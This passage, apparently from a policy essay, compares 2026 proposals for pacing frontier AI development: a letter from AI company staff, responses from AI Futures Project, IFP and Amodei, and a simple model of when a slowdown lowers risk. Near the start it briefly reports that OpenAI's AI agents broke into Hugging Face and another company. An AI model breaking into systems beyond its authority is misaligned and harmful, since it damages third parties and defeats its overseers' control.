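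In 2026 the question moved from individual careers to government policy. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The letter came a little over a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and another company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

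In August AI Futures Project suggested how the US government might pace AI development. It could order a temporary pause, or require companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research. It could instead restrict companies to models at least nine months old for AI research, or limit the risk each company may create. The group's members all favoured piloting some form of pacing immediately, but disagreed about whether to start slowing development sharply.

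IFP answered the July letter the same month and was more sceptical. It found good evidence that AI is taking over AI research, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous that would be. It also called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. IFP proposed that governments first set thresholds for dangerous research, then push companies to move staff and computing power elsewhere only if those companies cross one.

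Then in September Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants AI companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries to coordinate limits on their companies, and governments to seek a global agreement. He writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the time. In his view, using the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, but researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

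These four documents claim quite different benefits for the time they would gain:

| | Benefits for alignment research | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Not mentioned separately, though "emerging risks" could include it | Security measures and stronger oversight; some signatories add time for societies to adapt |
| AI Futures Project | More computing power for safety; more time to work with capable AI | Better institutions; earlier public access to new models; in a footnote, protection against misuse and remedies for job losses |
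| IFP | One possible use for the staff and computing power that companies move | Wider use of existing AI and greater resilience, with separate proposals for government expertise and verification |
| Amodei | An extra year or two, which could "greatly reduce" the risk | Time for public deliberation |

The letter's signatories work at AI companies, yet the letter devotes the most space to security and oversight. Amodei relies mainly on alignment, while IFP recommends many measures that would be useful even if nobody slowed down.

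*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) also treats pacing largely as a way to stop AI from overwhelming institutions. Leicht expects governments to try it eventually, but says nobody knows what it would mean in practice. He warns that if supporters don't work out the details now, policymakers will use a flawed version later.

### Does the case for pacing depend on M?

If Amodei is right that a year or two of alignment research would greatly reduce the risk, research may justify that much delay by itself, and M matters little. But Lifland doesn't think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI, and he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If he is right, research is a weaker reason for a short slowdown, and the case for one depends more on what governments and everyone else do with the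 time.

The United States could gain perhaps a year at most by slowing down alone. AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies are four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because they rely partly on copying American models. Slowing down alone also risks letting a less careful rival take the lead, which the rate N/T doesn't account for.

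Suppose that a waiting period gains four months and that the greater danger from rivals adds one percentage point of risk. In the complements example, a year of research is worth 2 points and everything together is worth 5.25. The results for four months are:

| What counts | Gain from four months | Added danger from rivals | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only (M = 1) | 0.67 points | 1 point | Risk rises by 0.33 points |
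| Everything (M = 2.6) | 1.75 points | 1 point | Risk falls by 0.75 points |

The decision reverses when M is 1.5. But M may well be close to 1 for these four months unless some laws or security projects are already nearly finished and people know the delay is coming. No agency or hospital could have planned for OpenAI's pause in training after the break-in.

M also depends on the form of pacing. If companies must wait before using a new model for research, the public may get to use it before it helps build its successor. That would raise M by giving institutions more exposure to each model, which AI Futures Project considers good for society's response. A rule that raises the share of computing power for safety research from 5% to 25% would make the year more valuable but lower M, because the added value comes from research.

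The timing of a slowdown matters for the same reason. A fixed limit on computing power for AI research adds most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak. AI Futures Project would prefer to slow down later, when each month is worth more. But slowing down early gives regulators practice, and a government that waits for the perfect moment may miss it.

The case for an international slowdown depends much less on M. If the main rivals slow down together, there is less danger that one overtakes the other, and in the example research alone would justify any added danger below 0.67 points. That is one reason Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek a deal with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to stop and then resume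 in a worse position. The disagreement is about whether China would accept a deal and what happens if it doesn't, so a higher M can't settle it.

The July letter's actual request is easier to defend than a slowdown. Suppose there is a one in four chance that slowing AI for a year would lower the risk by 5 percentage points, and that otherwise it would raise the risk by 3. A government that can't tell which case it is in should not slow AI, because doing so would raise the risk by 1 point on average. A government that can tell would slow AI only when it would help, which would lower the risk by 1.25 points on average. Building the tools to slow AI and learning to recognise when to use them are therefore worthwhile even if a slowdown would probably do harm.

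This assumes that the government uses the tools well. Ilya Sutskever, who signed the letter, warned that a bad version could make things worse, and IFP wants to avoid creating a regulator that is easy to misuse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether AI companies should have this power over themselves. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

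The answer to Karpf's question affects how much the time is worth as well as who controls it. A company that slows itself down can give its own alignment researchers another month without telling anyone. But it can't make its rivals wait, and it can't give a legislature or a power company time to prepare unless they know about the delay and can trust it to last.
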